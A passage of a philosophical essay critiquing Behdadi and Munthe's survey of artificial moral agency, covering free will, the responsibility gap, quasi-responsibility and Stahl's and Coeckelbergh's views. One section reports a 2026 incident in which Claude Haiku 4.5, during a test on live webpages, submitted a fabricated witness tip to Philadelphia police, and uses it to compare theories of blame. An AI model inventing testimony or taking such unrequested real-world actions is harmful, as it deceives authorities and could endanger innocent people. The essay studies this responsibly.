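Other critics question whether acting for the right reasons matters so much. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a soldier who has sound moral judgment but picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time with a weapon that cannot use moral reasons but errs only 5 per cent of the time. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) adds that real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons either, and argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong ones is morally preferable. Both arguments concern which weapons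 to use and accept that the machine has no moral reasons, so neither shows that it is a moral agent. Semler addresses agency more directly, arguing that a nonconscious agent acts for a moral reason if it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right and therefore helps. Whether a given machine has such a belief and desire is again a question for the philosophy of mind.

### Free will and the source of action

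Philosophers have long argued about whether people could be free if determinism were true, meaning that earlier events and the laws of nature fixed everything that happens. Compatibilists think they could, for instance when they act on their own reasons and nobody forces them. Libertarians think that people are free and that determinism must therefore be false. Behdadi and Munthe observe that writers on artificial moral agency mostly skip this dispute. These writers assume that humans have free will and ask only whether a machine could be the source of its own actions and have the control this involves.

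The omission matters because, if Johnson's worm program runs on strictly deterministic code, a libertarian needs no further reason to deny that it is free, while a compatibilist has to look at how it makes its decisions. Himma gives the example of a person who behaves unfreely because someone has injected them with a drug that causes uncontrollable anger, and concludes that a free agent must at least be the direct cause of its behaviour. A compatibilist could accept this condition, and a program whose own stored states directly cause its behaviour might well meet it.

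According to the independence argument, this is not enough. Johnson describes a landmine, laid by soldiers during a battle, that kills a child many years later. Although nobody helps the mine explode, she calls it a mistake to think of it as autonomous, because its designer made it respond to pressure and the soldiers put it where it was. In her view, the worm program likewise acts together with its designer and user.

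The usual reply is that people are also shaped by others. Powers compares a child's DNA to software and hardware, and its upbringing to instructions from outside. Floridi and Sanders add that software often has no single author with a clear intention, since teams assemble it from ready-made components and other programs generate some of the code. Behdadi and Munthe conclude that a condition that excludes machines because someone designed them would also exclude humans.

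That is an inadequate answer to Johnson, who distinguishes natural things from things that people make for a purpose. Parents don't normally design a child to perform a function. The comparison with upbringing shows that outside causes do not rule out moral agency, but purposeful design might still do so. A better example would be a child whose parents chose the embryo for its musical talent and trained the child from the age of three to be a violinist. That child would have designers with a definite purpose and would still grow up to be a moral agent.

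Véliz accepts that genes and culture program people in some ways. But she argues that someone with a religious education may feel dissatisfied and change the course of her life, whereas an algorithm has no feelings to prompt it to change its programming. This defence now depends on whether the machine is sentient rather than on who made it. It resembles the strategy that Behdadi and Munthe consider most promising for critics, which is to tie independence to some moral competence that humans have and machines lack.

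The survey also cites Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf as suggesting that no machine could be independent enough for moral agency. The abstract of *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* is more limited: it denies moral agency only to the program with the fixed table. About a program that can fully modify its table and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions, it says only that the designer "retains strong moral responsibility". The passage that the survey quotes is also about the designer's responsibility, which does not rule out moral agency in the program. An officer who orders soldiers to shoot prisoners is responsible for the killing, but the soldiers are still moral agents. Behdadi and Munthe later quote part of the same passage, on how far a program may move from its original design, to support treating very advanced machines somewhat like growing children, but they leave out its warning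 that such changes do not relieve the designer of responsibility.

Johnson is the survey's one exception to the neglect of determinism, because she says that morality makes sense only if human behaviour has a "mysterious, non-deterministic aspect". Behdadi and Munthe suggest that people might build machines that have this aspect too, but they do not mention that she had already answered a version of this idea. She writes that some defenders of machine agency point to neural networks, which learn to behave in ways their programmers do not understand, and argue that such systems are non-deterministic just as people are. She replies that we have "no way of knowing" whether the two kinds of non-determinism are alike in the morally relevant way.

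This is a good answer to the survey's suggestion. Engineers cannot deliberately build in something that nobody can identify, and choosing targets at random would not make a worm program any freer. But the answer also undermines Johnson's own conclusion that computers "can never be" moral agents, since ignorance is a reason to suspend judgment. Nobody can inspect another person's freedom either. The one difference she says we know of is that humans and computers are embodied differently, and she does not explain why that should matter to freedom.

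## Responsibility, and why the survey finds a stalemate

### Agents without responsibility, and responsibility without agents

Being morally responsible for something requires more than causing it, which is why nobody blames a storm for the damage it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* sets out the usual account, on which people are morally responsible when their voluntary actions have outcomes that make it appropriate to praise or blame them.

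Behdadi and Munthe find that writers on artificial moral agency make different assumptions about how responsibility relates to moral agency. Some assume that only a moral agent can be responsible, while others assume that every moral agent must be responsible. A writer can accept one of these claims, both, or neither.

| Assumption | A moral agent that is not responsible | A responsible thing that is not a moral agent |
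|---|---|---|
| Only that responsibility requires agency | Possible | Impossible |
| Only that agency requires responsibility | Impossible | Possible |
| Both | Impossible | Impossible |
| Neither | Possible | Possible |

According to Behdadi and Munthe, philosophers outside the debate about machines normally hold that someone can be a moral agent without being responsible. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle is a moral agent but not to blame. The Andersons apply this idea to machines. They accept that a machine may lack the free will and intentionality it would need to be responsible, but they think it can still do the right thing and justify it.

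But people could blame the nurse, who only has an excuse this time, whereas the Andersons' machine can never be blamed. Behdadi and Munthe say that moral agency usually makes someone eligible for praise and blame. On that definition, a moral agent cannot be permanently exempt, so the Andersons need a weaker definition.

Behdadi and Munthe also point out a problem with it. Normally, if an agent does something wrong, the wrongness belongs to the agent as well as to the act, a condition philosophers call attributability. On Behdadi and Munthe's reading, the Andersons' machine can do wrong without the wrong being attributable to it. It is hard to see how this differs from saying only that something bad happened.

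Floridi and Sanders keep some attributability and give up only blame. They think a machine can be a source of evil, so people investigating a harm can sometimes stop at the machine without finding a guilty human. People may still censure or reprogram it. Behdadi and Munthe see an advantage in treating the machine's bad behaviour as more than a technical error.

Other writers allow responsibility without agency. Stahl, in *Responsible computers?* (2006), treats responsibility as something that people ascribe for a social purpose, mainly by attaching punishments and rewards. Conditions such as knowledge and freedom matter because threats don't usually work without them. If a sanction would do some good anyway, people can apply it without asking whether its target meets the conditions. He calls responsibility ascribed in this way "quasi-responsibility". His example is the planning software of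 a multinational company, which is so large that nobody can trace its decisions to individuals. If it did enough damage, a court could "sentence" it to death by banning its further use. Stahl admits that such sanctions eventually affect people, including shareholders and users, and he does not want to excuse humans from responsibility.

Behdadi and Munthe discuss Stahl under the assumption that agency requires responsibility, but his view depends instead on denying that responsibility requires agency. In *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), Stahl had already argued that computers are not moral agents, because they do not grasp the meaning of their data, but that there might be good reasons to hold them responsible anyway.

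The survey attributes the same view, less accurately, to Mark Coeckelbergh. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009), he argues that people ascribe responsibility to one another on the basis of appearances, and that they may do the same with machines. But a machine has this "virtual" responsibility only if it appears to be a moral agent, and he thought that no robot of the time did. He says that people should blame users and designers until one does. He also does not base the idea on social goals, although the survey says he does. He doubts that punishing machines would benefit society and suspects that it would make it less humane.

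### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that learning machines upset the usual way of assigning responsibility. One example is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money.

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies what it will do and passes control to the operator through the manual. If the machine works as specified, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. But the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. The manufacturer could not have predicted what it did that day, and the operator did not instruct it to do so. Some machines also learn by trial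 and error while they work, so mistakes are part of how they learn, and better engineering would not have removed them. He concludes that for a growing class of harms nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Behdadi and Munthe say that the Andersons, and Floridi and Sanders, create such a gap because the machines they describe do wrong and nobody is to blame. But in Matthias's argument the gap comes from the loss of human control, so it would be just as wide whether or not the lift was a moral agent. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. So people can still be responsible for putting a machine to use, even if nobody is responsible for what it then does.

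Several authors propose to close the gap by sharing responsibility among designers, users, investors and others involved. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, consider a military robot that chooses its own ends but cannot feel anything. Punishing the robot would be pointless, and it would be unfair to punish a programmer who could not control it. They suggest that before anyone deploys such robots, a person of high rank should sign a "blank check", accepting the blame, and perhaps the praise, for whatever the robots do. A ship's captain already accepts something similar. If nobody is willing to sign, they say, the robots should not be deployed. Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, suggests that Stahl's quasi-responsibility might be another way to handle the gap.

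Behdadi and Munthe raise an objection based on theories of desert, according to which a moral agent who does wrong can deserve blame for it. If the robot is a moral agent, an officer's promise to take the blame cannot remove any blame the robot deserves. Dismissing these theories would require an ethical argument, and it is not enough to define machines as moral agents that never deserve blame.

The point about definitions seems right. The objection to the officer taking the blame is weaker, because she can deserve blame for her own decision to risk other people's lives, whatever the robot deserves. Champagne and Tonkens themselves say that, in a sense, people should still hold the robot responsible and only lack a meaningful way to do so. A theory of desert would still rule out punishing the officer as if she had done the killing herself.

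### A false tip to the police

An incident from 2026 can be used to compare these views. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that on 18 July the AI company Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One of the pages concerned an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude used the form to say that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

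Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October. According to its report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The tip was flagged as spam and went no further. The police nevertheless called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

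A person who invented a witness statement about a murder would have done something seriously wrong. On Johnson's view, Claude did nothing wrong because it has no intention to act, and the people who built and tested it are responsible for the tip. The Andersons would ask whether sending the tip was morally correct. It was not, so on the survey's reading, Claude did something wrong but is not responsible for it.

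Floridi and Sanders would first have to choose a level of abstraction. The police saw a single message, which is too little to show that a system changes its own rules, so at the police's level Claude is not an agent. Someone at Anthropic who compared many runs might conclude otherwise. If Claude counts as an agent, and people set the tolerance for invented testimony at zero, then it is a source of evil, but nobody should blame it.

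Stahl would ask instead which sanction would help. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. This looks much like his kind of sanction, except that it applied to every model under test. Stahl's account leaves open whether the sanction is for the model, which ordinary customers also use, or for the test that gave the model access to live webpages.

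Coeckelbergh's answer depends on how the sender appears to the observer. An officer reading the form would presumably have seen the sender as a human witness, and therefore as responsible. Someone who knew that the message came from an automated test might see no moral agent. Coeckelbergh would then blame the users and designers and expect them to show that they were not responsible.

The incident does not leave much of a responsibility gap. Nobody at Anthropic could have predicted this message, but people chose to run the test on live webpages and wrote a list of forbidden actions that left out forms. Most of the positions therefore support the same immediate steps: Anthropic should explain what happened, change its tests and monitor them better. The police complaint about the delay also concerns something only people could have fixed.

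The views differ more in a worse case. Suppose the instructions had forbidden forms, Anthropic had taken every reasonable precaution, and detectives had arrested an innocent man because of the tip. Johnson would still hold the people behind the system responsible. Matthias would probably say that nobody could fairly be blamed, and Floridi and Sanders would let the search for a culprit end with Claude. Under Champagne and Tonkens's scheme, a named executive would have signed for the risk before the test began and would now have to answer for it. Some of these answers depend on whether Claude is a moral agent, but the man could hold the executive to account without settling that question.

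### The three conclusions and the proposal

Behdadi and Munthe draw three conclusions from their survey:

1. **The debate overstates the role of consciousness.** Most authors who require it do so for the sake of something else, such as rationality or moral competence, which could consist in dispositions. Behdadi and Munthe allow that some kinds of moral competence may need consciousness.
2. **Participants often use different concepts of moral agency.** It is therefore unclear which positions conflict, or whether opponents are even answering the same question.
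3. **The dispute between the standard and functionalist views settles little about how to treat machines.** People who disagree about what moral agency is could still agree to treat a machine as if it were a moral agent.

Behdadi and Munthe propose that philosophers ask how far people ought to include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as blaming and sharing responsibility. They want this question to replace the questions of what a moral agent is and whether machines qualify.

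### Whose confusion it is

The survey lists some authors on both sides of the question of whether consciousness is essential to moral agency. Behdadi and Munthe cite eight works as defending the claim that it is. One is a 2010 paper by Coeckelbergh, which they also cite among the works that deny it. Another is the paper by Champagne and Tonkens, which the survey also cites for the view that responsibility may require consciousness while moral agency does not, and for a close link between agency and blame.

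The survey is mostly at fault in the case of Champagne and Tonkens. They hold throughout that a robot without feelings could choose its ends and act deliberately, and that the difficulty is in punishing it. This fits the view that only responsibility requires consciousness. Champagne and Tonkens are partly at fault too, because they say both that such a robot should be responsible for its actions and that it would not qualify as a responsible agent.

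Coeckelbergh belongs on neither list. In his 2009 paper, he sets out the standard account, including its requirement of consciousness, and then recommends staying agnostic about what goes on inside a machine. A hurried reader could think he is defending the requirement when he describes it, or denying it when he recommends agnosticism. He fits under the epistemic argument, which the survey already covers, and he calls his own approach an "as if" approach.

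The eight also include Johansson and Purves et al., though neither clearly requires consciousness. Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper on killer robots is included too, but Champagne and Tonkens describe its argument as being about who can be punished. This brings the doubtful entries to at least five of the eight, so the conclusion that the debate overstates the role of consciousness may be partly a product of how the survey counted. In a smaller error, a footnote defines Floridi and Sanders's artificial agents by the "standardist" conditions, which come from Johnson.

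The conclusion about differing concepts is more secure, because Semler's eight meanings of "moral agent" support it independently. But Behdadi and Munthe also count some things as confusion that are not. They complain of new terms such as "quasi-responsibility" and "virtual" agency, but Stahl introduced "quasi-responsibility" so that nobody would mistake it for ordinary responsibility, and he explained how the two differ. Behdadi and Munthe concede that writers like him may have been trying to escape the deadlock.

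### Deciding without settling who is an agent

The proposal assumes that people can decide how to include machines in their practices without first deciding which machines are moral agents. This is plausible for many decisions. People don't need a theory of agency to work out whether Anthropic should have reported the tip sooner, or whether a model should have access to live webpages.

Blame is harder. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether, if social value justifies holding machines responsible, people should also hold infants responsible when that would be useful. Most people would say no, and the obvious reason is that infants cannot understand or control what they do. The old debate was about this kind of reason. If it settles the matter for infants, philosophers still have to decide whether it does so for machines, even if they drop the term "moral agent".

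Behdadi and Munthe also discuss a related difficulty they call the demarcation problem. A criterion strict enough to keep machines out of a practice may also exclude some humans who should be in it, while loosening it to include those humans may let in machines that have no claim to inclusion. They say they are unsure how serious the problem is.

Still, their approach has one clear advantage over a single list of conditions, because its answer can vary between practices. A hospital could include a diagnostic system in its reviews of errors and ask it to explain what went wrong, without anyone thinking that the staff should resent the system.

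Behdadi's later work returns to the question of what moral agency is. *Nonhuman Moral Agency* treats attributing agency to animals and machines as a question about what people ought to do, as the survey recommended. But its practice-focused account also defines moral agency, and under that definition agency in animals and machines is more plausible than philosophers commonly assume. The account still overlaps with capacity-focused ones, because competence in responsibility practices is also something a machine can have or lack, and someone would have to find out which. A 2025 thesis from Lund, *How to build nice robots*, tries to bridge the two kinds of account.

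The title of the last paper in Behdadi's thesis, "Moral Patiency Grounds Partial Moral Agency", suggests a link between patiency and agency that Behdadi and Munthe declined to assume in the survey. If that link exists, and if being a patient depends on being able to feel, then feeling does matter to moral agency, though as one route to partial agency and not as a requirement for it.
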